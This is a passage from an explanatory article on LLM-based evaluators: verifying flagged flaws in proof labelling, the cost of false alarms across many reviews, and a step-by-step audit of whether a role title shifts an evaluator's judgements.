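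Shao and colleagues used such a procedure to label new proofs for training. The verifier analysed each proof several times. Whenever an analysis reported a flaw, the model checked that claim several times and kept it only if most checks confirmed it. The proof's label was the lowest score it received, provided that enough confirmed analyses gave that score. If no claim survived, the proof received full marks. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

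The procedure works because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. The second step becomes more important as the number of reviews grows. In a separate search for proofs of hard problems, Shao and colleagues looked for proofs that passed all 64 analyses. If each analysis independently had a 1% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, about 47% of sound proofs would fail at least one.

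Trębacz and colleagues' experience also supports a quick first pass followed by more careful checking. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with little computation, and extra computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The comparison used only bugs people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many new ones the extra computation found.

A severe critic is harder to justify when nobody can check its claims, as with many complaints about style or importance, and it is risky when its rejections take effect automatically. In either case, the developer should remove the critic's severity or move its cut-off.

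### An audit procedure

A developer can find out whether a role affects a particular evaluator with a smaller version of the experiment outlined earlier:

1. Collect sound and faulty items that resemble the evaluator's real work, and check their labels with tests or by hand. Include subtle faults as well as obvious ones. To show that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%, the evaluator has to review around 300 sound items without a single false alarm.
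2. Run every item with the current role title, no title, an unrelated title, and a title that suggests the opposite habit, such as "supportive teacher". Change nothing else in the prompt. For an arbiter, run the test for splitting the difference under each title.
3. Repeat this with at least five wordings of the request, including some that reverse the question. Run part of the test twice to see how much the verdicts change by chance.
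4. Calculate the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d' and c for each title and wording. Look for a shift in c that goes the same way under most wordings. If d' is low under every title, the evaluator needs better evidence or a better model, and a new title won't help.
5. Read a sample of the false alarms to catch wrong labels. If the evaluator also edits the work, count the items it repairs and the items it breaks separately, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does for programs.
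6. Choose a remedy and test it on new items, counting the extra misses as well as the false alarms it removes.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate.
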